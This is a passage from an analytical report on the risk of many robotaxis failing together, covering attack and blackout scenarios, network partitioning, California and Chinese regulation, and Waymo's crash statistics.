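### Robotaxis' share of the traffic

No measured figure for robotaxis' share of San Francisco's traffic appears to be public, but it can be roughly estimated. During the December 2025 blackout, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. The number of cars in Waymo's recalls has since risen by nearly half. If the San Francisco fleet grew at the same rate, it would now have about 1,200 cars. Assuming, as a guess, that 20,000 to 80,000 vehicles are moving in the city at a busy hour, robotaxis would be 1.5 to 6 percent of them.

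An attacker who stopped every Waymo in San Francisco would probably not stop traffic across the whole city. Waymo's 4,488 recalled cars would average about 400 in each of the 11 American cities that Hong (2026) counts in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street*. In the Manhattan model, even 2,500 stopped cars left more than 95 percent of the street links open, though they could block a neighbourhood.

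A fleet can still do serious harm far below the threshold. In the blackout, one Waymo held up an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late, while nearly all of the city's other streets were open.

Fleets are also growing. Uber planned to put at least 20,000 Lucid cars on the road over six years, using driving software from the start-up Nuro, according to Gil (2026) in *Uber’s Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area*. If 5,000 of them worked in a city with 50,000 vehicles on the move, they would make up 10 percent of the traffic, enough in the Manhattan model to hold up emergency vehicles at rush hour.

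### What the model leaves out

The Manhattan model describes the streets just after an attack and does not include anyone clearing them. Some private owners could push a disabled car to the kerb, but an empty robotaxi has to wait for a crew. After a mass stoppage, the last robotaxis to be cleared may wait for hours.

The model also checks only whether an open route exists, not whether the diverted traffic would fit on it. Yunker told Georgia Tech that including the effects of this traffic would probably significantly lower the number of cars an attacker needs. In *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues later simulated these effects on grids of one-lane roads. Jams spread from the blocked roads to neighbouring ones, and even a small share of hacked cars eventually caused serious gridlock.

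*Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (Vivek, 2020) models a small grid of 80 roads in which an average trip uses five. Initially, blocking one road cuts off about 6 percent of trips, and blocking 40 cuts off about 90 percent. The queues then grow until they fill the whole grid. Vivek applied the same reasoning to rush hour in Boston, where almost 80 percent of the fastest routes pass through 5 percent of the junctions. If junctions like these were blocked, stopped vehicles would fill half of the city's road space in two to four hours.

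These later results are probably too pessimistic. In the simulations, nobody reopens a road, and drivers whose fastest route is blocked join the queue instead of looking for another route. Real drivers turn round, and the police divert them. The Boston result is more useful as evidence that the location of stopped cars matters than as a forecast of how quickly a city's traffic would stop.

The Manhattan model places the cars at random and ignores junctions. Both simplifications probably make robotaxis look less disruptive than they are. Cars with the same software tend to choose the same streets, as Cruise's did when they twice blocked the same corner. A car stopped in a junction can block two streets instead of one.

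The study considers only cars that stop. An attacker who could interfere with brakes or steering, as Miller and Valasek did, might injure many people without blocking many streets.

### Attacks so far

As of late November 2026, nobody has publicly reported an attack that stopped a commercial driverless fleet. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, a September 2026 round-up of robotaxi failures, attributes mass stoppages to malfunctions and outside events such as power cuts. Police in Wuhan said a "system malfunction" caused the stoppage there but gave no details, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026).

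The nearest case in San Francisco was a prank in July 2025. Riley Walz, a local app developer, gathered 50 people one evening on a long dead-end street, and they all ordered a Waymo at the same time. Nobody got in, and Waymo charged each of them $5. The company eventually disabled rides within two blocks until the morning, according to SFist's *50 Waymos sent to dead end SF street in pranksters DDOS attack* (2025). Walz called it a denial-of-service attack, the usual term for flooding a computer service with requests, but he and his friends didn't break into any system. He compared the effect to the end of a big concert.

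Attackers did something similar to ordinary taxis in Moscow on 1 September 2022. They used the ride-hailing app Yandex Taxi to send several dozen drivers to one district, and traffic on part of a main road stood still for about 40 minutes, according to Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit*. Every car had a human driver, so a shared dispatch system can cause many cars to fail at once even when they don't share driving software. The National Law Review reported that Yandex said it had since added a way to detect such attacks.

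In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled empty robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets (Fortune, 2023). This was slower than a remote attack because they had to walk up to each car. Since an intruder could reach the cars through a company's servers, recent security research also covers systems well outside the car. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025), a research survey, lists cloud services and update systems among possible targets. According to *Connected and Exposed* (2025), researchers got into several carmakers' internal systems in 2022 through badly secured connections and retrieved location histories and personal data from thousands of vehicles. Reading data is very different from controlling cars, but these breaches show that one weak server can expose many vehicles.

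NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a security assessment by EU member states with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, identified 107 risks and ranked 14 as the most important, according to the summary in Connected Automated Driving's *NIS Cooperation Group* (2026). A list of risks does not show how likely any of them is. The absence of a known attack is only modest reassurance, because driverless fleets have been large for just a few years and companies may not disclose failed attempts. Louay Abdelkader of QNX, which sells software for cars, told Hong that AI now helps attackers find and exploit flaws much faster. The claim is plausible, though he has a commercial interest in making it.

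### Dividing the fleet's network

Vivek and colleagues proposed limiting how many cars an attacker can reach through one network. If 20 separate networks each connected 5 percent of a city's cars, an attacker who got into one of them would have less than a 10 percent chance of splitting Manhattan's street network into disconnected parts. Ideally, neighbouring cars would be on different networks, so that they couldn't block a road together. Dividing the cars this way works well because, as the number of stopped cars falls, the chance of blocking a road with several lanes falls much faster.

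Waymo's San Francisco fleet makes up an estimated 1.5 to 6 percent of traffic. That is already about the size of one such network, so the limit would require Waymo to change little today. Protecting a single neighbourhood or an ambulance route would require a smaller limit.

The 20 networks also have to be separate in practice. If they use the same software, a flaw that lets an attacker into one may let them into the others, and if one set of staff passwords controls them all, an attacker who steals those passwords can reach every network. Dividing the network would then mainly give the company time to notice the first break-in and secure the others. Using different software gives stronger protection. Waymo already does this in part, since its newer vans run on a separate sixth-generation system that the June 2026 recall did not cover, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti. But two systems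 cost more to develop and test, and the vans may still depend on the same dispatch servers and remote staff as the older cars.

Dividing the remote staff would make cars wait longer for help even when nothing has gone wrong. In the earlier example, 70 people shared 50 requests a minute, and only about one request in 200 had to wait. If the company split them into ten teams of seven, each handling five requests a minute, about one request in three would have to wait, for an average of 30 seconds. The company could instead keep the staff together and divide only the systems that can command cars or change their software. An attacker who broke into the staff's system could then still reach the whole fleet, unless the cars limited what remote staff could make them do.

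A car can provide some protection itself. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of machines that rely on central computers, argues that a robot must be able to reject commands that are unsafe or arrive too late. A robotaxi on a ring road could reject an order to stop dead and drive to the shoulder instead. That would protect it from an intruder and from an employee's mistake, which is one of the two explanations for Wuhan. It would not help if the intruder could remove the check by sending the car a false update.

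## Rules for whole fleets: California and China in 2026

Unless a regulator intervenes, a company decides whether to divide its network, keep spare remote staff or try new software on a few cars first. In 2026 California's DMV replaced its rules for driverless vehicles, and China temporarily stopped issuing new permits after the Wuhan outage. California's rules are public, but most of what outsiders know about China's measures comes from anonymous sources in news reports.

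### How California's rules came about

The California DMV consulted the public on a first draft of its autonomous vehicle rules in spring 2025 and on a revised version from 3 to 18 December, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The second consultation closed two days before the San Francisco blackout. After one more revision, the DMV announced the final rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Some parts took effect immediately and others later.

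The emergency provisions come from a 2024 state law, AB 1777. An amended version of the bill, in LegiScan's *CA AB1777*, already provides for an emergency phone line and orders to clear an area within two minutes. These provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Legislators were probably thinking of the robotaxis that had got in the way of fire crews a few at a time, not of several hundred cars waiting for remote staff.

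### Emergency calls and orders to clear an area

The rules for commercial service are in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Since 1 July, a robotaxi company has had to certify that:

- Its emergency line has enough staff to answer within 30 seconds whenever its cars are on the road.
- Police or firefighters beside a car can reach remote staff within 30 seconds through the car's own voice link.
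- Remote staff can hold the car still, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it.
- Within two minutes of an official's message, the company will direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area.

During the blackout, dispatchers spent most of two hours and 36 minutes on hold with Waymo. If Waymo had answered each of their 31 calls within 30 seconds, they would have waited about 16 minutes at most. The rule should also be cheap to meet, because a small dedicated team could probably handle the calls. At five minutes each, 31 calls over five hours would keep one person busy about half the time.

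However, the rules set no deadline for moving the car after someone answers the phone. A company could also meet the 30-second limit by taking staff away from the cars' own requests, which would then wait longer.

The two-minute limit applies only to sending the order. In its announcement, the DMV added that cars already inside the area must leave, but it gave no deadline. After companies complained that an earlier draft went beyond the 2024 law, the DMV changed its definition to match. An order to leave would have done little to help the Waymos stuck in traffic near the Presidio on 4 July, three days after the rule took effect, because they had no way out.

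Dispatchers, firefighters and police officers can all send these orders by any commonly available means of communication. This helps in an emergency, but it also gives an impostor a way to move many cars with one message. Companies must certify that their cars meet industry standards for resisting cyber-attacks and false control commands. It is unclear whether those standards would protect against a forged message that the company itself believed was real.

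### Remote staff and lost connections

California's rules on commercial service refer to the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* for the requirements on remote staff. A company must tell the DMV how it assigns requests from cars and how it sets the number of workers on duty. It may give each worker only the types of request that person is trained to handle. Workers need a valid driving licence, but the rule does not specify the issuing country.

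The rules set no minimum number of staff per car and no limit on how long a car may wait for an answer. A company could accurately describe having enough staff for an ordinary day and still have a backlog of requests in the next blackout. The DMV can at least ask the company how it would handle a surge, whereas the companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their cars needed help.

The rules on lost connections are more relevant to what went wrong in Wuhan. A company must monitor its cars through a redundant communications network and describe what the cars can do if the link fails. It must also explain how a car stops safely after its driving system fails, including how it moves away from traffic "to the extent practicable" or continues to a suitable place.

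That qualification is reasonable, but it lets the company judge when pulling over is practicable. The rules also don't require the redundant network to use separate towers or cables, so a company might comply by using two providers whose networks would fail together.

### Reports of stopped cars

Robotaxi companies must report stopped cars to the DMV every quarter. The first report covers the first full quarter after the rules took effect, which would be July to September 2026 if they took effect in April. Companies that supply privately owned cars may leave out the time and location of each stop and the car's identification number, so robotaxi companies evidently have to include them. The DMV could use those details to tell whether 60 stops happened on 60 different days or on one evening at three junctions.

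A quarterly report comes too late to help during a stoppage, but it could reveal small clusters of stopped cars before a large one occurs. A regulator with the times and locations of Cruise's 2022 outages might have asked what the cars had in common.

Police officers can also send a company a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. A dozen similar notices at the DMV could reveal a hidden fault that the cars share, even if it looks like an isolated mistake in each one.

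### Restricting part of a fleet

The DMV can now reduce the number of cars a company runs in an area, limit the places, road types, weather or hours in which they drive, or require a person on board. In August 2023 it had already told Cruise to halve its fleet, but the new rules set out these intermediate steps. A partial restriction is useful when all the cars share a hidden fault that only one kind of driving triggers.

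It can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a substantial likelihood that a severe injury will occur or get worse before an investigation can finish. Otherwise it generally has to give 30 days' notice. Driving into work zones, which led to the November freeway ban, fits this definition better than merely stopping does. A stoppage might qualify if it held up ambulances, but probably not if it blocked only buses.

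The DMV can also immediately suspend cars with an open federal recall of their driving software. If the whole fleet shares one version, this could mean every car. After Waymo's November recall for closed freeway lanes, the DMV could apparently have suspended all the affected cars in California. It let them keep driving on ordinary streets, where the fault did not matter.

To end a restriction, the company must give the DMV data on how it has corrected the problem. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the freeway ban also covers driverless testing, so Waymo must rely on evidence from simulation, cars with a safety driver, or driving outside California. The ban protects road workers, but the first driverless cars to return may encounter problems that those tests missed.

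### China's freeze on new permits

The Star reported that China's industry ministry and two other agencies met in April 2026 with officials from cities with robotaxis or driverless-car trials, and told local governments to carry out reviews. By 29 April the authorities had stopped issuing permits for cars that need no human to intervene. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new trials or expand to other cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Reuters could not immediately verify the freeze.

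Chinese authorities finished an industry-wide review in late June and then gradually resumed issuing permits in some cities, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Momenta received one of the first permits, for trials in Shenzhen, as Internet Info Agency's *Momenta Robotaxi Secures Shenzhen Road Testing Permit* (2026) reported on 21 July. The freeze therefore seems to have lasted about two to three months, though no official dates are public.

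Shenzhen, meanwhile, loosened its own rules. On 25 May it passed a revision that prepared the way for citywide robotaxis, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026). The revision took effect on 1 July, so the freeze looks more like a pause for inspection than a lasting policy change.

Stopping growth was a sensible precaution, because recovery crews take longer to clear the roads when more cars stop at once. But it did nothing to correct cars already in service. The authorities reportedly stopped only one service altogether, Baidu's in Wuhan.

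The freeze also delayed companies whose cars had not stopped. The delay would be easier to justify if their cars, like Baidu's, halted in a traffic lane when they lost contact. If a mistaken order from Baidu's engineers stopped its cars, rivals would need to check who could send commands to their own fleets. Because the cause is still undisclosed, outsiders cannot tell whether the delay made any fleet safer.

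The most relevant Chinese measure is the draft national standard on how cars stop without remote help. It applies to individual cars, but it would also help when many lose contact at once. The Star reported in late July that Beijing was still drafting rules for highly automated driving.

### What the rules leave out

The table applies both countries' measures to the four ways in which cars can fail together.

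| Shared cause | California | China | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared latent fault | Test mileage, police notices, partial restrictions | Industry-wide review | No limit on cars with the same software |
| Faulty update | General duty to show that the software is safe | No specific measure reported | No duty to try an update on a few cars first |
| Lost central service | Redundant network and a plan for lost contact | Draft standard on stopping without remote help | No test with many cars offline |
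| Outside event | Emergency line, area orders, security standards | No specific measure reported | No minimum remote staffing for a surge |

California requires most companies to drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before starting commercial service. Fifty cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish each stage in ten days. If a fault causes one serious collision in 10 million miles, as Cruise's might have, the chance of seeing one in 50,000 miles is only about 0.5 percent.

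A company needs the DMV's approval to drive in a new area, at different hours or on a new type of road, but not to add cars of the same model or install new software. Before a driverless test, it must tell local authorities how many cars it will use, but the equivalent notice for commercial service does not have to include a number. Yet a company can have a far larger backlog with 2,000 cars than with 200, even if every car drives the same way.

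The rules come closest to requiring a test of mass failure in the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the cars are safe enough. In it, companies must describe how they test their incident plans, such as through simulations or tabletop exercises, but the rules do not specify a scenario or a standard to meet. A regulator could, for example, ask a company to simulate losing its main server at 5 pm with every car on the road, and measure how many cars still blocked a lane after ten minutes.

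California's deployment rules set no limit on how many cars may use one software version or server. Limiting how many cars could receive a new version at first would delay safety corrections as well as bad updates. If a company with 4,000 cars could update only 1,000 in the first week, and the old software caused one crash per 10,000 car-days, the other 3,000 cars would have about two crashes that week. Such a limit would need an exception for urgent safety corrections, and companies might call too many updates urgent.

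The deployment rules also don't require a company to bring its cars back in stages after a suspension. The DMV could arrange a staged return by replacing a ban with a limit on the number of cars. In Wuhan, residents saw Baidu's cars on the road from early July, some with safety drivers. Waymo returned to freeways city by city. Both companies evidently saw some value in returning gradually, but neither case shows that regulators required it.

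### Federal proposals and the UK Act

The United States has no federal law specifically on driverless vehicle safety. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 was still a draft bill in May, and versions from 2017 and 2021 had failed, according to Gioino (2026) in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. NHTSA can oversee recalls of shared faults, but a shortage of remote staff is harder to treat as a vehicle defect. A federal rule on remote staff would make particular sense because the same people serve cars in several states.

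The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how a car drives itself. It also provides for licensed operators, who oversee journeys without a responsible person in the car, and for inspectors, who investigate incidents without assigning blame. Because an operator's licence covers the company's whole service, it would be a natural place to set conditions on staffing or mass stoppages. The Act leaves most details to later regulations and does not itself require a test in which many cars fail.

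### Arguments over cost and delay

Companies objected mainly to the paperwork in the California draft. They said listing every permitted route for heavy trucks would become burdensome as they expanded, and the DMV dropped the requirement. It also kept the existing two-year term for testing permits and asked for a description of the evidence in a safety case instead of all the evidence.

Some of these changes probably do little harm to safety. Companies used to have to report each time a test driver switched off the automated system, even as a routine precaution. The DMV concluded that those reports did not provide meaningful insight into safety and replaced them with reports of failures that affect driving. Industry did not oppose the rules as a whole. Kodiak, which develops driverless trucks, said they provided clarity while maintaining oversight, according to Transport Topics' *California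 Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

City officials reply that weak rules also burden the public. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's emergency department, complained at the March hearing that police officers and firefighters were having to move robotaxis themselves and were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". California's rules require companies to let officials move a car and to explain how, which should save time at a fire. But the rules do not require companies to have enough recovery crews of their own, so they may make it easier for companies to leave the work to the city.

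In Aaj News' *Waymo's outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators would be "derelict" if they did not require evidence that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake, a worse emergency than a blackout. The final California rules still do not name any such scenario.

Spare remote staff would be the most obvious continuing expense. In the earlier example, a company needed 30 more people to handle 100 requests a minute. Keeping 30 extra people on duty around the clock takes about 263,000 working hours a year, which would cost $10.5 million at an assumed $40 an hour, including overheads. At Waymo's half a million trips a week, that is about 40 cents a trip. On-call staff could cost less if they could start within a few minutes.

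The same requirement would be much harder for a start-up with 50 cars and few passengers to meet. Koopman and Cummings's proposal to add permit conditions above a certain fleet size largely avoids this problem, because small companies could begin service without preparing for a surge they cannot yet cause. The threshold would have to count cars in each city as well as in the whole fleet, since 500 cars in San Francisco can block far more of its streets than 500 spread over ten cities.

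## Average crash rates and the risk of many cars failing together

If robotaxis prevent injuries, strict rules may lead to more injuries, because humans may drive instead when a rule delays or forbids a robotaxi ride. Most of the evidence on injuries comes from Waymo, which publishes how far its cars drive and how often they crash. These figures are averages over millions of miles, so they provide little information about what happens when many cars fail together.

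### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of all human drivers in the same places. The human figures come from police records, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the human figure, because drivers don't report about 32 percent of them to the police.

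| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent lower |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. They were in about 183 crashes with any injury, compared with an expected 1,024. These counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The biggest improvement was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where there were 15 injury crashes compared with an expected 404. Rear-end collisions were only about half the expected number, perhaps because careful driving does little to prevent being hit from behind.

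Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it thinks its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable comparison. But its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news article based on federal reports, describes one from September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road, and died after an oncoming car hit him and drove off.

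Waymo's staff produced the comparison. Referees for scientific journals have reviewed the method, and anyone can download the crash list and repeat the calculation, but nobody outside the company can check the mileage.

### Independent checks and their doubts

The most thorough outside study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines*, a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), uses the crash reports that driverless car companies must file with NHTSA. Because these include scrapes too minor for an ordinary driver to report, the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent.

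That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. Given the small number of crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be from 60 to 75 percent. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was 81 percent lower, close to the company's own figure.

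The results varied between cities. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, though Waymo had driven too little there for the figure to be reliable.

In San Francisco, too, the comparison depends heavily on which human drivers are used. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS estimate 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a small part of this gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole built-up area around the city and Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets its cars use. Waymo's choice seems fairer for its purpose, but it also makes its cars look better. Even against the lower human rate of 1.27, Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is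 47 percent lower, though the two figures cover different years and count injuries differently.

Teoh and colleagues list several limitations of their study. They had to judge subjectively, from short and often redacted crash descriptions, whether someone would have called the police. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes, and they had no mileage data by speed limit to correct for this. They also had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures.

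Empty cars raise another doubt, because nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. If half of all its miles were empty, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become 1.34 per million miles with a passenger, and its advantage over human drivers would shrink from 82 to 64 percent, which is still large. Empty cars also add traffic, but Waymo would have to drive about 5.6 miles for each human mile it replaced before injuries rose.

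Newer cars explain very little of the difference in claims between Waymo and human drivers, although some critics argue that the comparison mostly shows the benefit of new cars with automatic brakes over old cars without them. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested this argument with insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 86 and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models. The types of crash are also evidence against the critics' argument, because automatic brakes mainly prevent a car from running into the one in front, whereas Waymo's biggest gains came at junctions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which covers every company that files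 federal reports, compares types of crash without using mileage, and its results agree with Waymo's on this point.

Crash counts are of little use for comparing risks without mileage. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo had 797 crashes in six months under the federal definition. However, in 41 percent of the vehicle collisions Waymo has reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that a company whose cars drive more miles will report more crashes even if they drive equally well. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for a comparison, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for Zoox, for example. IIHS president David Harkey said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data system "isn't good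 enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

Together, these studies make it very likely that Waymo's driving on ordinary city streets has led to fewer injuries per mile than the average human's. That average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. The finding does not extend to freeways, where Waymo has had trouble with work zones, or to other companies.

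It also applies less firmly to Waymo's newest software, because the record combines every version the company has used. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week. If a new version were as dangerous as an average human driver, the fleet would average about 1.7 serious-injury crashes in its first two weeks using it. There would still be about an 18 percent chance of having none, so two weeks without such a crash would be weak evidence that the new version is safer than a human driver.

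### What an average omits

Waymo's comparison counts only collisions in which something touched its car. It includes a crash in which a driver runs into a Waymo stopped in the road, but not one in which the driver swerves around the Waymo and hits someone else. Waymo has a fair reason for this, since police records would not count its car as having crashed in the second case either. The comparison also does not count an ambulance stuck behind a stopped Waymo. According to Infobae, Koopman argues that safety dashboards of this kind can serve as public relations and play down rare situations and embarrassing traffic jams.

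Adding stopped cars to the dashboard would help, but an average of those would still hide whether they stopped separately or together. A formula from probability theory makes the difference clear. Take a fleet of N cars, and let p be the chance that any one of them is stopped at a given moment. Let r be the correlation between any two cars. It is 0 if knowing that one car has stopped gives no information about the other, and 1 if they always stop together. Then:

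- The mean number of stopped cars is Np.
- The variance, which measures how far the number strays from the mean, is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

The correlation r affects the variance of the number of stopped cars but not the mean. If a stopped car counts as 1 and a moving car as 0, each car has a variance of p(1 − p), and N cars that fail independently have a total variance of Np(1 − p). Correlation adds rp(1 − p) for each car paired with each of the others. There are N(N − 1) such pairings, so even a small correlation matters a lot in a large fleet.

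Suppose N is 4,000 and p is 0.001. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. On average, four cars are stopped. If cars fail independently, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 2, so fewer than ten cars will nearly always be stopped. If r is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 13.

When one car has stopped, even a correlation of 0.01 raises the chance that each of the others has stopped too to about 1.1 percent, eleven times the usual figure. On average, about 44 other cars in the fleet will then have stopped, compared with four if the cars were independent.

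Nor does r fully describe the danger. The two middle rows of the table have the same mean and the same correlation.

| Correlation | What happens over a year | Mean stopped | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A few cars stopped at any time, for separate reasons | 4 | 2 |
| 0.01 | About 4 stopped nearly all the time, and all 4,000 for 5 minutes | 4 | 13 |
| 0.01 | About 3 stopped nearly all the time, and about 130 for a total of 88 hours | 4 | 13 |
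| 1 | None stopped nearly all the time, and all 4,000 for 9 hours | 4 | 126 |

A city could probably ignore the five-minute outage. The 88 hours with 130 stopped cars might come from a series of storms, each disrupting a neighbourhood. In the last row, the whole fleet is stopped for 0.1 percent of the year, or about nine hours. If those hours came all at once on a weekday, people would remember them for decades. The average number of stopped cars would still be the same for all four fleets.

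### Why many safe miles are weak evidence about rare shared failures

A large fleet quickly collects evidence about ordinary crashes. A thousand cars on different streets encounter different drivers and pedestrians, so one day of their driving provides nearly as much evidence as a thousand days of driving by one car. Waymo treats crashes as independent in its statistics, which is reasonable for most crashes but not for those in which two of its cars hit the same towed pickup.

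Those thousand cars count as only one observation of whether the central servers fail. They all used the same servers, software and remote staff that day, so if the servers were working for one car, they were working for the whole fleet.

Counting every car's day as a separate trial can greatly overstate the evidence that total stoppages of a fleet are rare. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, one can be 95 percent confident that its chance per trial is below about 3/n. If a fleet of 4,000 cars has run for three years, or 1,095 days, without a total stoppage, the chance per day is probably below 0.0027, which still allows for about one stoppage a year. An analyst who counted 4.4 million car-days as separate trials would conclude instead that a car gets caught in such a stoppage less than once in 1.5 million days, which is too optimistic by a factor of 4,000. Adding cars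 to the fleet would make this mistaken figure look better without adding any days of evidence. Even the days are not quite equivalent trials, since a company changes its servers and software over three years.

The formula leads to a similar limit. With r at 0.01, an observer who checks all 4,000 cars at one moment learns as much about p as they would from checking 98 independent cars. That number cannot exceed 1 divided by r, which is 100, however large the fleet becomes.

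Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied a related problem, where one system runs many times in succession and the results may be correlated. For example, a sudden change in driving conditions might cause a driverless car to make several mistakes in a row. They found that an assessor who assumes the runs are independent can be too confident after a long test without failures, although in some cases the assumption does no harm. A test with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than a test with a few. One possible explanation is that a few isolated failures are evidence that failures do not cluster, while a long run without failures may be due to luck. Their analysis concerns successive runs rather than many cars at one moment, but the warning against assuming independence applies to both.

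Economists worry about the same thing in finance. Banks can normally absorb one another's losses because the losses have different causes. In the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve staff members writing in their own names, study many AI agents that make financial decisions using the same underlying model. In their mathematical model, a fault in the shared AI model affects every agent, and worst-case losses have a minimum that does not fall as the number of agents grows. They conclude that monitoring cannot remove this minimum and that only limiting the shared dependence beforehand can.

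Their conclusion is too strong for most robotaxi stoppages because it depends on irreversible harm. A stopped car can drive on, and a company that notices quickly can shorten the stoppage. The conclusion fits better where a delay of minutes could change the outcome, as it may for a patient waiting for an ambulance.

### Do the stoppages matter beside the crashes avoided?

Even if all of this is true, the stoppages may still be a minor problem. Waymo estimates that its cars, which drive a little over 4 million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days, or about 45 a year. The mass stoppages so far, including the San Francisco blackout, are not known to have seriously injured anyone. If a terrible stoppage happened once every ten years, it would have to do as much harm as 450 serious-injury crashes to cancel the benefit, or 225 if Waymo's estimate is twice the true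 figure.

People who hold this view also suspect a double standard. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), an organisation of state road safety offices, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that Americans had expected driverless cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" with many deaths. He was responding to a study of crashes, but the complaint also applies to stoppages. A traffic jam with 100 empty robotaxis makes the news, while injuries avoided that month do not, because there is no event to report.

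The opposing view is that harm rises faster than the number of stopped cars. When many cars stop together, recovery crews take longer to reach each one, and an ambulance may find no way round. The effect could be even greater during an evacuation. If a hillside district has only one road out, with two lanes leading away from the fire, one stopped car blocks half the road, and a second beside it blocks the rest, leaving no other way to drive out.

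The choice between these views determines whether correlation matters. If harm is proportional to the number of stopped cars, only the mean matters, and the four fleets in the table are equally bad. If harm rises with the square of the number, ten cars stopped together do 100 times as much harm as one, and the average harm is the variance plus the square of the mean. That is 20 for the independent fleet, 180 for a correlation of 0.01, and 16,000 for a correlation of 1. The fully correlated fleet therefore does 800 times as much harm as the independent one, with the same average number of stopped cars.

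A fleet with ten times as many cars avoids about ten times as many crashes, but under the square rule it does 100 times as much harm if all the cars stop together. Suppose stoppages now cancel 1 percent of the benefit, though nobody knows the real figure. They would then cancel 10 percent in a fleet ten times as large and all of it in one 100 times as large. The two positions are therefore compatible, since one could be right about today's fleets and the other about much larger ones.

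However, the square rule can't hold indefinitely. Once a road is blocked, another 20 cars joining the queue add little harm, and they don't further delay an ambulance that already can't get through. A growing company also spreads its cars over more cities, and a stoppage in Phoenix does not block a street in Atlanta. In an evacuation, robotaxis that kept working could transport people who have no car. Human drivers also have breakdowns, run out of fuel and abandon their cars.

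The first position is stronger on present evidence. Several studies support the claim that driverless cars reduce injuries, and the known harm from stoppages is small. But supporters of this position are comparing a benefit that appears every week with a harm that might appear once in twenty years. Large driverless fleets have existed for only a few years, so the lack of a disaster so far is to be expected under either view.

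### Data that would decide between them

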